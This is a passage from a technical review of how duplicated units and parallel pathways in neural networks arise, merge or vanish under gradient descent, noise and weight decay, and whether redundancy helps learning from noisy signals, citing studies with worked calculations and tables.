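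Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network the weights determine which units are active. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained a ReLU network with 128 hidden units on a task of four examples that a gated network could solve with either two pathways or four. The ReLU network's loss followed the curve of whichever gated network learned faster, and the arrangement of the examples determined which one was faster. In a larger task, where the correct answers depended on context, ReLU networks formed groups of units that they reused in several contexts, rather than a separate module for each. Networks therefore tend to share units even when the gates aren't set by hand, at least in these small artificial tasks.

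### ReLU units with the same starting output

In all the cases so far, the winning pathway started stronger or had a better position in the network. Wang's preprint *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (August 2026) shows that units can start with identical outputs and still end with completely different roles.

The method relies on the rescaling property of ReLU units, which lets a larger outgoing weight exactly offset smaller incoming weights. Wang trained eight units to reproduce the output of a single fixed ReLU unit, the teacher. The eight units' incoming weight vectors all pointed in the same direction, at an angle to the teacher's, and each unit began with one eighth of the teacher's strength. When all eight also had the same ratio of outgoing to incoming weight, they remained exact duplicates. They turned towards the teacher together, and each ended up producing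 one eighth of the teacher's output.

Wang then gave one unit a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights, and gave the other seven the reverse. In the main example, the favoured unit has an outgoing weight of about 5.66 and an incoming vector of length 0.022, and the other seven have these values swapped. The product is 0.125 for every unit, so the network computes the same function as before. This time the favoured unit learned the teacher's direction and produced the whole output, while the contributions of the other seven fell to zero. The two networks made the same predictions as each other both before and after training.

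The difference comes from how quickly each unit's incoming weight vector changes direction. The gradient for these weights is proportional to the unit's outgoing weight, and an update of a given size turns a short vector through a larger angle than a long one. The turning speed therefore depends on the outgoing weight divided by the length of the incoming vector. This ratio is about 256 for the favoured unit and 1/256 for the others, so the favoured unit turns about 65,000 times as fast for the same error. The speed at which a unit's contribution grows or shrinks depends on the square of the outgoing weight plus the square of the incoming vector's length, which is the same for all eight units.

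The slow units don't reach the teacher's direction later and reclaim a share, because the same error drives all eight units. Once the favoured unit is close to the teacher, the error falls exponentially, and the gradient turning the slow units shrinks with it. Wang proves that their total remaining turn is an angle of order 1/D², where D is the difference between the squared outgoing weight and the squared length of the incoming vector (32 in the example). Doubling D therefore cuts the bound on this angle to a quarter.

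The slow units are then stuck pointing in the wrong direction, where any contribution they make leaves an error. The favoured unit can match the teacher exactly without them, so training shrinks their contributions to zero. The weaker linear pathway, by contrast, stops growing when the error reaches zero and keeps whatever strength it has, because every split with the right total fits the data equally well. Wang's slow units keep their long incoming vectors, but their outgoing weights shrink to zero, so they end up idle and no longer duplicate the favoured unit.

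The proof covers a narrow case with normally distributed inputs, one target feature, a starting angle of at most 60 degrees, and an imbalance D above a threshold that rises with the number of units. An imbalance of 32 is extreme, and ordinary random starting weights would be unlikely to produce it in one unit and its opposite in the other seven. In Wang's simulations, which go somewhat further than the proof, the same unit won in every run with a limited sample of data, and small differences between the starting units did not change the result.

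Other simulations used two target features and eight units with different starting directions. In all 20 runs at each imbalance tested, moving the favourable scaling to a different pair of units changed which units learned the features. However, when both favoured units started nearer the same feature, other units sometimes kept part of the second feature, so faster learning evidently does not always make up for a worse starting direction.

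### Flat regions and saddle points

Copies also affect how long training takes. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, analysed networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and a single output. They began with a small network at a critical point, a setting of the weights where every gradient is zero. They then split one hidden unit into two copies, as in the merging rule. If the original has outgoing weight v, the copies have λv and (1 − λ)v, for any number λ.

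The larger network computes the same function, and all its gradients are zero too. Each copy's outgoing weight has the same gradient as the original's, and the gradient for its incoming weights is the original's multiplied by λ or 1 − λ, so both remain zero. This holds for every λ, so one critical point of the small network becomes a line of critical points in the large one.

Whether training can leave this line depends on what happens to the loss when the copies separate. Take a unit with one input, no bias and incoming weight w, and move the copies to w + (1 − λ)d and w − λd. To first order, their effects on the output cancel. The remaining change in the loss is

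½ λ(1 − λ) A d²,

where A is a sum over the training examples. Each example contributes v times the slope of the loss with respect to the output, times the curvature of the activation function at that example, times the squared input.

Suppose A is positive. When λ is between 0 and 1, the copies' outgoing weights have the same sign, and separating the copies raises the loss. Each such point is a local minimum, so gradient descent pulls nearly equal copies back together. When λ is below 0 or above 1, the outgoing weights have opposite signs, and separating the copies lowers the loss. These points are saddles, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Copies with outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.5 would therefore be pulled back together, while copies with 10.4 and −9.6 could separate, even though both pairs compute the same function. If A is negative, the two cases swap. With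 several inputs, A becomes a matrix. If it is positive in some directions and negative in others, every point on the line is a saddle.

So a hidden layer of tanh units can merge near-copies as well as separate them, which was not expected from the linear pathways. The result also depends on the remaining error. If the small network already fits every example exactly, the slope of the loss is zero for each example, so A is zero too. The gradient then neither merges nor separates the copies, and they can stay as they are. Similarly, Wang's slow units stopped turning when no error remained.

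Saddles slow training without stopping it. Near a saddle the gradient is almost zero, and the gap between two copies grows roughly exponentially from its initial size, so a gap of one millionth takes about three times as long to reach full size as a gap of 1%. In the meantime, the loss hardly changes.

Fukumizu and Amari describe a slower kind of plateau for lines that contain both local minima and saddles. The network first settles on the part of the line made up of minima. If training uses one example at a time, gradient noise then moves the weights randomly along the line, where the function and the loss stay the same. The network escapes only when this random walk reaches the saddles. The loss then suddenly drops again, after a period in which training seemed to have finished.

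## Which other forces in training keep, merge or remove copies?

The growth equations for parallel pathways assume tiny steps, gradients computed on the full data and no weight decay. Practical training usually breaks all three assumptions, and these differences do not all affect copies in the same way.

### Large steps

One gradient step changes the total strength of n parallel linear pathways by about ηλe, where η is the step size, e is the error and

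λ = L(s₁^(2−2/L) + … + sₙ^(2−2/L)).

This follows from the growth rate of each pathway, L s^(2−2/L) e. Once the pathways fit the data, λ is also the sharpness, as Kim and Lee prove for pathways whose layers all have equal weights. A small error e therefore becomes (1 − ηλ)e after the next step. If a single three-layer pathway carries a total strength of 1, λ is 3. With a learning rate of η = 0.5, the error switches sign and halves at every step, but with η = 0.8 it switches sign and grows by 40%, so training cannot settle on that solution. Training can settle only where λ is below 2/η.

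Dividing the same total evenly among n pathways multiplies the sharpness by n^(2/L−1), where L is the number of layers. For two pathways, this factor is 0.79 with three layers and 0.54 with 20. An even split can therefore be stable at step sizes where a single dominant pathway would be unstable.

Training at such a step size has two phases. At first the strengths are small, so the sharpness is low and the strongest pathway grows faster than the others, as it does with tiny steps. As this pathway approaches full strength, the sharpness rises above 2/η. The error then oscillates instead of decaying, and the oscillation moves strength from the dominant pathway to the others.

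The three-layer case shows why. With tiny steps, the gap between the pathways' reciprocals, 1/u, stays constant. A larger step changes a layer weight u to u + ηeu², which changes its reciprocal to approximately

1/u − ηe + η²e²u.

The term ηe is the same for every pathway, so it does not change the gap between their reciprocals. The last term is positive whether the error is positive or negative, and it is larger for the stronger pathway. That pathway has the smaller reciprocal, so the gap narrows at every step. With layer weights of 1 and 0.5, a step size of 0.8 and an error of 0.1 in either direction, the gap starts at 1 and narrows by about 0.003 per step. With tiny steps, η² is negligible and the error vanishes before the gap changes noticeably.

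Rebalancing stops once the sharpness has fallen to 2/η, which may happen before the split is even. For two three-layer pathways and a step size of 0.8, it stops at shares of about 73% and 27%. An even split requires a step size of 0.84. The table gives the limits for two pathways with a total strength of 1.

| Layers | One pathway is unstable above | An even split is stable below | The dominant pathway cannot flip sign below |
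|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

The last column is a safety limit. Above it, a bad overshoot can flip the sign of the dominant pathway's weights, which ends the rebalancing. With two pathways, the even split becomes unstable well below that point. With seven or more three-layer pathways, or four or more 20-layer ones, the order reverses and the sign flip limits the step size. Kim and Lee suggest that this may be one reason why warm-up, the common practice of starting with small steps and increasing them, helps. Small steps avoid the sign flip while one pathway dominates, and larger steps can rebalance the network afterwards.

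Spreading a weak feature across pathways takes a larger step size than spreading a strong one. A feature of strength 0.5 in a single three-layer pathway has a sharpness of 1.19, so it stays in that pathway at any step size below 1.68. A step size of 0.8 would therefore spread a feature of strength 1 over both pathways but leave the weaker feature in one. In the simulations by Shi and colleagues, the strongest features were the most concentrated under slow training. They are also the first features that large steps spread across pathways.

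Large steps can even counteract a difference in depth. Kim and Lee trained pairs of pathways with three, five or seven layers from equal starting strengths. The shallower pathway grew faster, and oscillations then moved some of its signal into the deeper one. For three and seven layers, the sharpness formula puts the flattest division at about 81% in the shallow pathway and 19% in the deep one. Kim and Lee also write that a signal concentrated in the shallow pathway gives a sharper solution than the same signal in the deep one, but by their own formula this is true only for signals below about 0.11. At a strength of 1, the sharpness is 3 for the shallow pathway and 7 for the deep one. Their main conclusion still holds, because dividing the signal lowers the sharpness to about 2.7.

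The evidence for rebalancing is good in linear networks and limited elsewhere. In runs with two 20-layer pathways, strength moved to the weaker pathway whenever the step size exceeded the limit, and the sharpness settled at 2/η. Kim and Lee also tested a network with two three-layer tanh pathways. At about half the step size that destabilises a single linear pathway, one pathway became dominant. At the step size that produces an even split in linear networks, the two pathways ended up close to equal, although tanh networks typically needed slightly larger steps to balance fully. The proof covers only networks already near the even split, and it assumes that the sharpness stays close to 2/η. Kim and Lee do not prove that every network with a dominant pathway gets close to an even split.

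### Gradient noise

The results above all used gradients computed on the full data. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gradient noise from small batches can draw similar units together, although it might be expected to drive them apart.

Training cannot leave certain weight settings, whatever batches it draws. In one, two units share all their weights. In another, a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. If that unit's activation function is zero at zero, as tanh and ReLU are, the gradients of all these weights are zero. In a layer of 512 units, any of the 512 could reach this all-zero setting, and any of the 130,816 pairs could become identical.

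Near such a setting, the noise is proportional to the distance from it. Two identical units have no noise in the gap between them, and two nearly identical ones have very little. This noise can shrink a gap even while the average gradient widens it. Suppose each step multiplies the gap by either 1.6 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.1, so the average gap grows by 10% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the gap by 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96. After 1,000 steps, a typical gap is about a billionth of its original size, and the average is huge only because of extremely rare runs.

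In continuous time, let the gradient widen a gap x at the rate μx, and let the noise have standard deviation ζx. The typical logarithm of the gap then changes at the rate μ − ζ²/2, so the gap collapses if

μ < ζ²/2.

In a small-batch approximation, ζ² is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, so larger steps and smaller batches should both promote collapse.

Chen and colleagues' main example is a single weight x with loss ¼(x² − μ)². The loss is zero at x = √μ and x = −√μ, with a local maximum between them at x = 0. They set μ to 1.5, so the condition predicts collapse once ζ exceeds about 1.73. In simulations with ζ = 0.1, the weight stayed near one of the two minima. With ζ = 1 it spread out towards zero, and with ζ = 2.5 it collapsed onto zero, where noise kept it even though the loss there is 0.56.

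The argument is weaker for real units, which have many weights. Under the many-dimensional version of the condition, noise pulls two units together most effectively when it acts mainly along the line between them. Noise of equal strength in every direction would pull units together in one dimension, have no net effect in two, and drive them apart in three or more. Gradient noise is usually very uneven across directions, so merging is possible under the theory but not guaranteed.

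Chen and colleagues looked for merged units in two standard image networks, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth function, because ReLU's rescaling property complicates the search for identical units. They counted a unit as vanished if its weights were below 10% of the largest in its layer, and two units as identical if their incoming and outgoing weights together differed by less than 10%. After 100,000 training steps for VGG-16 and a million for ResNet-18, several layers contained large groups of nearly identical units. In VGG-16, the share of distinct units dropped particularly sharply where the layer width doubles from 256 filters to 512.

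Larger step sizes generally left fewer distinct units. However, every run also used weight decay, which pulls similar units together by shrinking both, and weight decay acts faster at larger step sizes. At the strength used, 0.0005, a weight with no other gradient would keep 61% of its value after 100,000 steps of size 0.01, but less than 1% after as many steps of size 0.1. The runs also used momentum, which speeds up the decay in both cases. The step-size results therefore do not isolate the effect of the noise. The runs that kept the step size fixed and randomly mislabelled some images are a better test. More mislabelling left fewer distinct units, although it also changes what the network has to learn.

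Under the theory, smaller batches should have acted like larger steps, but the number of distinct units did not vary with batch size in any simple way. Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is how training draws its batches and randomly alters the images, neither of which the theory models.

The count of distinct units also falls by one whether two units merge or one vanishes, but these outcomes have opposite consequences for robustness. Only merging adds an exact duplicate. The merged units have equal outgoing weights too, which is the split that best limits the damage if one of them fails.

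### Long early training at a large step size

Training at a large step size often helps a network generalise even after its loss has stopped improving. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the collapse of some features. Their theory predicts that, in a two-layer linear network, a feature's strength falls to zero if its signal in the data is below half the step size times the variance of the noise. Weak features, which often reflect accidents of the training examples, therefore disappear first.

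Reducing the step size lowers this threshold, and some of the collapsed features begin to grow again. They grow exponentially, so their recovery time depends on how close to zero they came. If a feature shrinks tenfold every 1,000 steps at the large step size and grows tenfold every 500 steps after the reduction, each extra 1,000 steps at the large step size adds 500 steps to its recovery, and training may end before it recovers.

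To test this, they trained networks on 1,024 noisy examples generated by eight real features, with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. Training ran for 50,000 steps at a step size of 3, then 10,000 at 0.3. Networks with more gradient noise ended with lower error on new data. In this case, the gradient noise removed entire features, along with any copies of them.

The image networks followed the same pattern. At a step size of 0.1, their training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. Chen and colleagues reduced the step size to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Networks whose step size was reduced later had fewer distinct units at the time of the reduction and higher final accuracy. Longer training at a large step size also gives weight decay more time to act, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the link between fewer distinct units and better generalisation than for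 noise as the cause.

### Noise in the weights themselves

Noise can also enter each weight separately, as it might in a brain. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. They added independent random noise to the weight updates at every step. The error soon levelled off, but as they continued training for far longer, the share of units that responded to at least one input slowly fell. The remaining units became more informative about the animal's position, and performance did not get worse.

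The result held up well across 1,151 simulations with different tasks, activation functions and learning rules. In almost all of them, excluding those with noise in the target outputs, the share of active units kept falling long after the error had levelled off. Noise in the targets made activity sparser but silenced fewer units. Plain gradient descent without noise changed nothing after the error had levelled off. In a series that varied only the amount of noise, the networks that had time to finish all reached about the same share of active units. The amount of noise affected how long this took, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

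Ratzon and colleagues attribute the decline in active units to a slow drift towards flatter regions of the loss. A ReLU unit that stays below its threshold on every input outputs zero, so small random changes to its weights have no effect. Silencing a unit therefore makes the loss flatter. Four data sets of recordings from the mouse hippocampus showed a similar trend, as the number of active cells fell and the information about position per cell rose, but the recordings cannot show that the same mechanism was responsible.

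Pressure toward flatness favors copies in deep linear pathways, where sharing a signal makes the solution flatter, but it can remove them in a ReLU layer, where silencing surplus units has the same effect. Unlike gradient noise, independent noise in each weight also separates exact duplicates immediately. Whether a copy survives noise therefore depends on the source of the noise and on whether the unit can switch off completely.

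### Weight decay

The weight-decay penalty on a pathway of strength s is smallest when all L weights are equal to s^(1/L), which gives a least cost of

L s^(2/L).

With L layers, the penalty is L for a single pathway of strength 1 and L × 2^(1−2/L) for two equal pathways of strength ½. With one layer, the penalty is 0.5 for the pair and 1 for the single pathway, so it favours sharing. With two layers, it is 2 for both arrangements. With three layers, it is 3.78 for the pair and 3 for the single pathway, so it favours the single pathway. With 20 layers, it is 37.3 for the pair and 20 for the single pathway.

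The growth equation shows how training gets there. With weight decay of strength c, each layer weight u has the percentage growth rate

u^(L−2) e − c.

With three layers, a pathway's growth rate is ue − c, where u is its layer weight and e is the remaining error. When the stronger pathway stops growing, its ue equals c. The weaker pathway has a smaller u, so its growth rate is negative and it shrinks towards zero. The 87–13 split in the earlier table, which was permanent without weight decay, would gradually become 100–0. With two layers, the rate doesn't depend on u, so both pathways grow or shrink by the same percentage. With one layer, the rate is e/u − c, which is higher for the weaker pathway until the two are equal.

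In deep pathways, large steps therefore favor sharing the signal, while weight decay favors concentrating it. Sharing among n pathways of L layers multiplies the sharpness by n^(2/L−1) and the weight penalty by the reciprocal, n^(1−2/L). With both forces present, weight decay should concentrate the signal until the sharpness reaches 2/η, where oscillations begin to push it back. For two three-layer pathways and a step size of η = 0.8, that would leave a split of roughly 73–27 even after very long training. This is only an inference from combining the two calculations, since Kim and Lee leave weight decay out of their analysis.

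The same formula appears in research on representation cost, which is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute a given function. For a linear network with L layers, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, the cost is L times the sum of the feature strengths, each raised to the power 2/L. With more than two layers, this cost favours functions with few features, called low-rank functions. Chen and colleagues credit several groups with showing that weight decay reduces rank, first in linear networks and then in deeper ones trained on small batches. They also cite theory by Arthur Jacot and experiments by Minyoung Huh and colleagues in which greater depth itself leads to low-rank functions.

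A low-rank network can still contain many copies. Suppose a fully connected linear network with three weight layers carries one feature of strength 1. With one active unit in each hidden layer, it needs three weights of 1, so the weight-decay penalty (the sum of squared weights) is 3. With two identical units in each hidden layer, it can use two incoming weights of about 0.71, four middle weights of 0.5 and two outgoing weights of about 0.71. The squares in each layer still add up to 1, so the penalty is again 3. Copies increase the penalty only when they form separate pathways, because each pathway then needs its own middle weights and cannot combine its signal with the others. This helps explain why weight decay can remove deep parallel pathways and yet be necessary for the clones in very wide networks.

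### Two layers as the neutral case

For linear pathways, the direction of all three effects depends on depth, and all three are neutral at two layers. The table compares them in a two-pathway network with a total strength of 1.

| Layers | Ratio of stronger to weaker pathway under tiny steps | Sharpness: one pathway, even split | Weight cost: one pathway, even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Falls towards 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 0.5 |
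| 2 | Stays constant | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | Rises | 3, 2.38 | 3, 3.78 |
| 20 | Rises | 20, 10.7 | 20, 37.3 |

With two layers, the growth rate, sharpness and penalty are all proportional to a pathway's strength s, so only the total strength across copies matters. With one layer, sharpness also doesn't favor any particular division of strength among the copies, because each pathway adds 1 to it at any strength.

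In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and so two layers of weights, weight decay neither favours nor discourages duplicate units. For example, a unit with an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1 can be split into two units whose weights are all about 0.71 without changing the function or the weight decay penalty.

Tanh units break the rule because they do not allow this rescaling. In the earlier example, a tanh unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 0.8, so its penalty, leaving out biases, is 4 + 0.64 = 4.64. Two copies with outgoing weights of 0.4 have a penalty of 8 + 0.32 = 8.32, because both need the full incoming weight. The even split had the lower penalty when both units had to keep their incoming weights, but a single unit has the lower penalty once an idle unit's incoming weight can shrink to zero. With one incoming weight per unit, two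 copies have a lower penalty only if the original outgoing weight is more than 1.41 times as large as the incoming one.

The growth and sharpness results also no longer depend on depth in a simple way. Fukumizu and Amari showed that nearly equal tanh units can merge or separate in a network with only two layers of weights, depending on the remaining error. In Wang's ReLU network, which also had one hidden layer, one unit came to dominate because the units' weights began with very different proportions. The linear calculations are most reliable for parallel branches whose activation functions are close to linear over the range they use.

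### Different circuits for the same training data

Weight decay can also favour one part of a network over another that does the same job by a different method. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that learn to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. One circuit can memorise the answers to the training examples, and another can implement a general rule. Both give the right answers on the training examples, so they are functionally redundant there, but only the general circuit gets new sums right.

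Some networks first memorise the examples and much later begin to answer new ones correctly, a delay known as grokking. Varma and colleagues explain it by efficiency, meaning how large an output a circuit produces for a given size of weights. Larger outputs make the network more confident and lower its training loss, while weight decay penalises the weights that produce them. The memorising circuit forms faster, but if a circuit that also works on new examples is more efficient, training gradually strengthens it and weakens the memorising one.

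A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it should need larger weights as the data set grows, while a general circuit should not. Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data for the general circuit to dominate. For outputs of a given size, memorising took larger weights on larger data sets, while the general circuit's weights stayed the same size. So there must be a critical amount of data below which memorising is more efficient.

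That led to the surprising prediction that a network which has already learned the general rule should lose it if training continues on too few examples, even if it has seen them all before. Test accuracy did fall sharply once the data set was below a certain size. As predicted, the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on the size at which this happened. The network had replaced a useful circuit with a worse one that gave the same outputs on the remaining data.

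Near the critical size, both circuits can survive. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six ended with intermediate accuracy on new sums, including one at 83%. They suspect that many of these networks would have generalised fully with more training.

A simplified model by Varma and colleagues links this to the weight penalty on parallel pathways. In the model, multiplying a circuit's output by w requires multiplying its weights by w^(1/κ), so the penalty grows as w^(2/κ), where κ represents the number of layers. Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large as the general circuit's to produce the same output. For a fixed total output with κ = 1, the penalty is lowest when the general circuit supplies 80% and the memorising circuit 20%. With κ = 2 or more, it is lowest when the general circuit supplies everything. At κ =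 2, every split has the same penalty only if the circuits are equally efficient.

Grokking can also occur without weight decay, though more slowly, and Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias, which weight decay reinforces.

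## Does redundancy help a network learn from noisy signals early in training?

Even if training eventually removes copies, a network might benefit from having them at the start. A network with random weights has learned nothing that could offset a misleading batch, and chance events early in training can have lasting effects, as small head starts do in deep pathways. If several routes lead to the same output, one bad signal should spoil only one of them while the others keep learning. Medler and Dawson (1994), in *Training redundant artificial neural networks*, cite a similar idea from biology, Leon's 1992 proposal that redundant brain structures let newborn animals learn from degraded stimuli with an immature nervous system.

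The argument assumes that a bad signal reaches one copy and misses the others. In ordinary training, it reaches all of them.

### Shared and independent noise

Take n copies that each consist of a single weight, with outputs that add up. At each step, gradient descent changes every weight by η(g + ξ), where η is the step size, g is the gradient signal from the full data and ξ is the gradient noise from the batch. The copies receive the same inputs and contribute to the same output error, so g and ξ are the same for all of them. Their total weight changes by

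nη(g + ξ).

The signal and the noise both grow by a factor of n, so their ratio doesn't change. A single weight with step size nη would follow the same course.

Even the extra speed disappears once the step size is tuned. With n copies, the sharpness is n times as high, so the largest stable step is 1/n as large. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, a single weight can reach its target in one noise-free step with a step size of η = 1. Sixteen copies can do the same with η = 1/16, but with η = 1 they would overshoot by 15 times the initial error. When each copy has several layers, the current weights determine how far each pathway moves, but for small steps they scale the signal and the noise by the same factor.

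Independent noise is different. If copy i receives g + ξᵢ, the signal in the total still grows n times, but the noise grows only √n times because the errors partly cancel. The ratio therefore improves by √n, or four times for 16 copies. If the noise in any two copies has correlation r, the improvement is

1/√(r + (1 − r)/n),

which follows from the earlier variance formula. With r = 0.2, 16 copies double the ratio, and no number of copies can improve it by more than about 2.24 times.

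The table shows how often a step moves the output in the wrong direction when the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation twice the signal.

| Copies | Correlation of the noise | Improvement in signal-to-noise ratio | Steps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 31% |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 31% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 2 | 16% |
| 16 | 0 | 4 | 2.3% |

Giving each copy its own batch would make the noise independent, but 16 copies would then need 16 times as many examples per step. A single unit trained on all of those examples in one batch would get the same fourfold improvement.

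The square-root gain is more useful when the noise arises inside each copy, where a larger batch can't remove it. Biological synapses are the clearest case. Raman and O'Leary, in *Optimal plasticity for memory maintenance during ongoing synaptic change*, point to experiments in which most synaptic change continued without learning or any known learning signal. Analogue chips that learn on the device would be another case if the errors in their weight updates are independent. In digital training, the noise has to be added on purpose, as Ratzon and colleagues did with their weight updates. Dropout also gives copies different gradients, because it switches them off at different steps.

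### Experiments with duplicated networks

Izui and Pentland (1990), in *Analysis of Neural Networks with Redundancy*, studied networks in which each neuron is duplicated. According to Medler and Dawson, Izui and Pentland predicted mathematically that these networks would be faster, more accurate and more stable, and confirmed this on two small problems, the exclusive-or function and the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. However, duplicates that share a learning signal take larger effective steps, so faster learning alone is not evidence that they filter out noise.

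In *Using Redundancy to Improve the Performance of Artificial Neural Networks*, Medler and Dawson copied whole networks. Their standard network had one hidden layer, with as many hidden units as inputs. The redundant version contained two to eight such networks side by side, each with its own random starting weights, and a final "decision unit" combined their outputs using trainable weights. The task was parity, for inputs of two to eight bits. They trained ten networks in each condition, stopping any that had not learned the task after 30,000 passes through the data. The table gives some of their results.

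| Bits | Standard networks that learned | Median passes | Networks with five copies that learned | Median passes | Passes × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 2,551 | 10 of 10 | 663 | 3,315 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 1,214 | 10 of 10 | 587 | 2,935 |
| 4 | 4 of 10 | 14,126 | 10 of 10 | 608 | 3,040 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 | 634 | 3,170 |
| 8 | 0 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 | 758 | 3,790 |

The last column adjusts for the extra computation that five copies require. By this measure, redundancy wasted computation on the two easiest tasks but gave a large gain on the harder ones. Medler and Dawson concluded that five copies were best overall because only that number succeeded in every run. The evidence that exactly five is best is weak, though, since seven and eight copies each failed in only one of 70 runs.

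The comparison also has confounds. The standard networks started with weights between −1 and 1, and the redundant ones with weights between −5 and 5. A later experiment gave both kinds the wider range, and the redundant networks still did much better. On seven-bit parity, with an S-shaped activation function, all ten redundant networks succeeded and none of the standard ones did. With a bell-shaped activation function, eight of ten standard networks learned the task, but they took a median of 2,744 passes, against 97 for the redundant ones. However, a network with five copies has five times as many hidden units, and Medler and Dawson did not train a standard network with that many for comparison.

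Averaging out gradient noise can't explain the result. Medler and Dawson trained on one example at a time, so the gradients were noisy, but every copy received the same example.

In their other task, the networks learned to convert the angles of a simulated robot's two eyes into the shoulder and elbow angles needed to reach an object. For the same amount of computation, the redundant networks did worse than the standard ones early in training but better by the end. The standard networks had a median error of about 0.70 after 1,000 passes, compared with about 1.09 for the redundant networks after 200 passes, which took the same computation. By the end, the median error was about 0.63 for the standard networks after 50,000 passes and 0.12 for the redundant ones after 10,000.

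### Copies with different starting points

Independent starting weights probably explain much of Medler and Dawson's success. If one network has probability p of starting well, the probability that at least one of n independently started networks does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.2 and n = 5, the chance is 67%. Five networks that start with identical weights, including their weights into the decision unit, have only a 20% chance, because gradient descent keeps them identical.

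Redundant networks learned seven-bit parity, while no standard network built from the same S-shaped units did, so a lucky start for one copy does not fully explain the benefit. The copies also combined partial solutions. In a redundant network that had learned three-bit parity, Medler and Dawson found that the best copy misclassified two of the eight patterns, which another copy classified correctly. A third copy had learned the opposite rule, responding to an even number of ones, and the decision unit gave its output a large negative weight. The copies were useful to one another because they differed, so they were no longer duplicates.

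Variety also explains the main result of *Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy* (Takiyama and Okada, 2012), that networks with more neurons learn faster. The paper models a person learning to reach for targets while something rotates the hand's movement. Each model neuron pushes the hand in its own randomly chosen direction, and together the neurons control only two outputs, the horizontal and vertical parts of the movement. Takiyama and Okada scaled the learning rate so that the total change per trial did not depend on the number of neurons, so larger networks did not learn faster simply by taking larger steps. Averages over 1,000 random sets of directions showed diminishing returns from adding neurons.

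With few neurons, the random directions tend to cluster, and the network is slow to correct errors at right angles to the cluster. If neuron i pushes at angle φᵢ, let R be the length of the average of the vectors (cos 2φᵢ, sin 2φᵢ). The error that is slowest to correct shrinks at 1 − R times the best possible rate. With random directions, this rate averages about 72% of the best possible with ten neurons, 91% with 100 and 97% with 1,000.

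Copying every neuron exactly would leave R unchanged, so it would not speed up learning in this model. Two neurons with directions at right angles already have R = 0 and learn at the full rate. Takiyama and Okada's claim that redundancy is both necessary and sufficient for the fastest learning holds only when the directions are random. In that case, a large population is unlikely to have an unfavorable set of directions.

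The same model also provides evidence that redundancy protects against independent noise. Takiyama and Okada added separate random fluctuations to each neuron's activity and, in other runs, to each weight update. In both cases, larger networks learned more steadily. A small network with a higher learning rate could learn nearly as fast as a large one, but much less steadily.

*Redundancy in synaptic connections enables neurons to learn optimally* (Hiratani and Fukai, 2018) applies a similar idea to single connections. In the mammalian cortex, one neuron often connects to another through several synapses. Hiratani and Fukai propose that this helps animals learn rapidly from little data, at close to the best possible rate. In their detailed model of a neuron in the visual cortex, how a synapse learns depends on its position on the dendrite, the branching structure that receives incoming signals.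 Synapses between the same two neurons can therefore learn differently, so the study is better evidence for varied connections than for exact duplicates.

### Why noisy synapses limit the best network size

Redundant neurons helped simulated networks learn from a noisy signal, but noise in the synapses limited how many were useful. In *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, Raman and O'Leary (2018) used a fixed "teacher" network to generate a task and trained "student" networks of three sizes to reproduce its output. The smallest student could already do so perfectly, so the extra neurons in the others were redundant, although they were not exact copies. When only the learning signal was noisy, larger students learned faster and reached a lower error over 1,000 training cycles, averaged across 12 simulations. When every synapse also had a little independent noise,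 performance improved up to a certain size and then got worse. This differs from the square-root calculation, which suggests that more copies always help when their noise is independent. The published version by Raman, Rotondo and O'Leary (2019), which has the same title, also concludes that synaptic noise sets a best network size for each task.

The difference comes from how the useful change scales with network size. In the square-root calculation, every copy receives the full signal g, so adding copies increases the total useful change. In Raman and O'Leary's analysis, the total useful change is fixed, so each synapse changes less as the network grows. The total noise in the learning rule is also fixed, but synaptic noise has a fixed size per synapse, so its total over N synapses grows as √N.

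A simplified calculation with n single-weight copies shows how this produces a best size. Suppose each update moves the weights a total distance α in the useful direction. This changes the output by α√n, because all the weights push it the same way. Noise in the learning rule moves the weights a total distance β in a random direction, which typically changes the output by β for any number of copies. Independent synaptic noise of size γ in each weight typically changes the output by γ√n. On average, the squared error stops falling when the output is wrong by

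[β² + n(α² + γ²)]/(2α√n).

The table gives this error for α = 0.05 and β = 1.

| Copies | Error without synaptic noise | Error with synaptic noise, γ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 64 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 11.0 |

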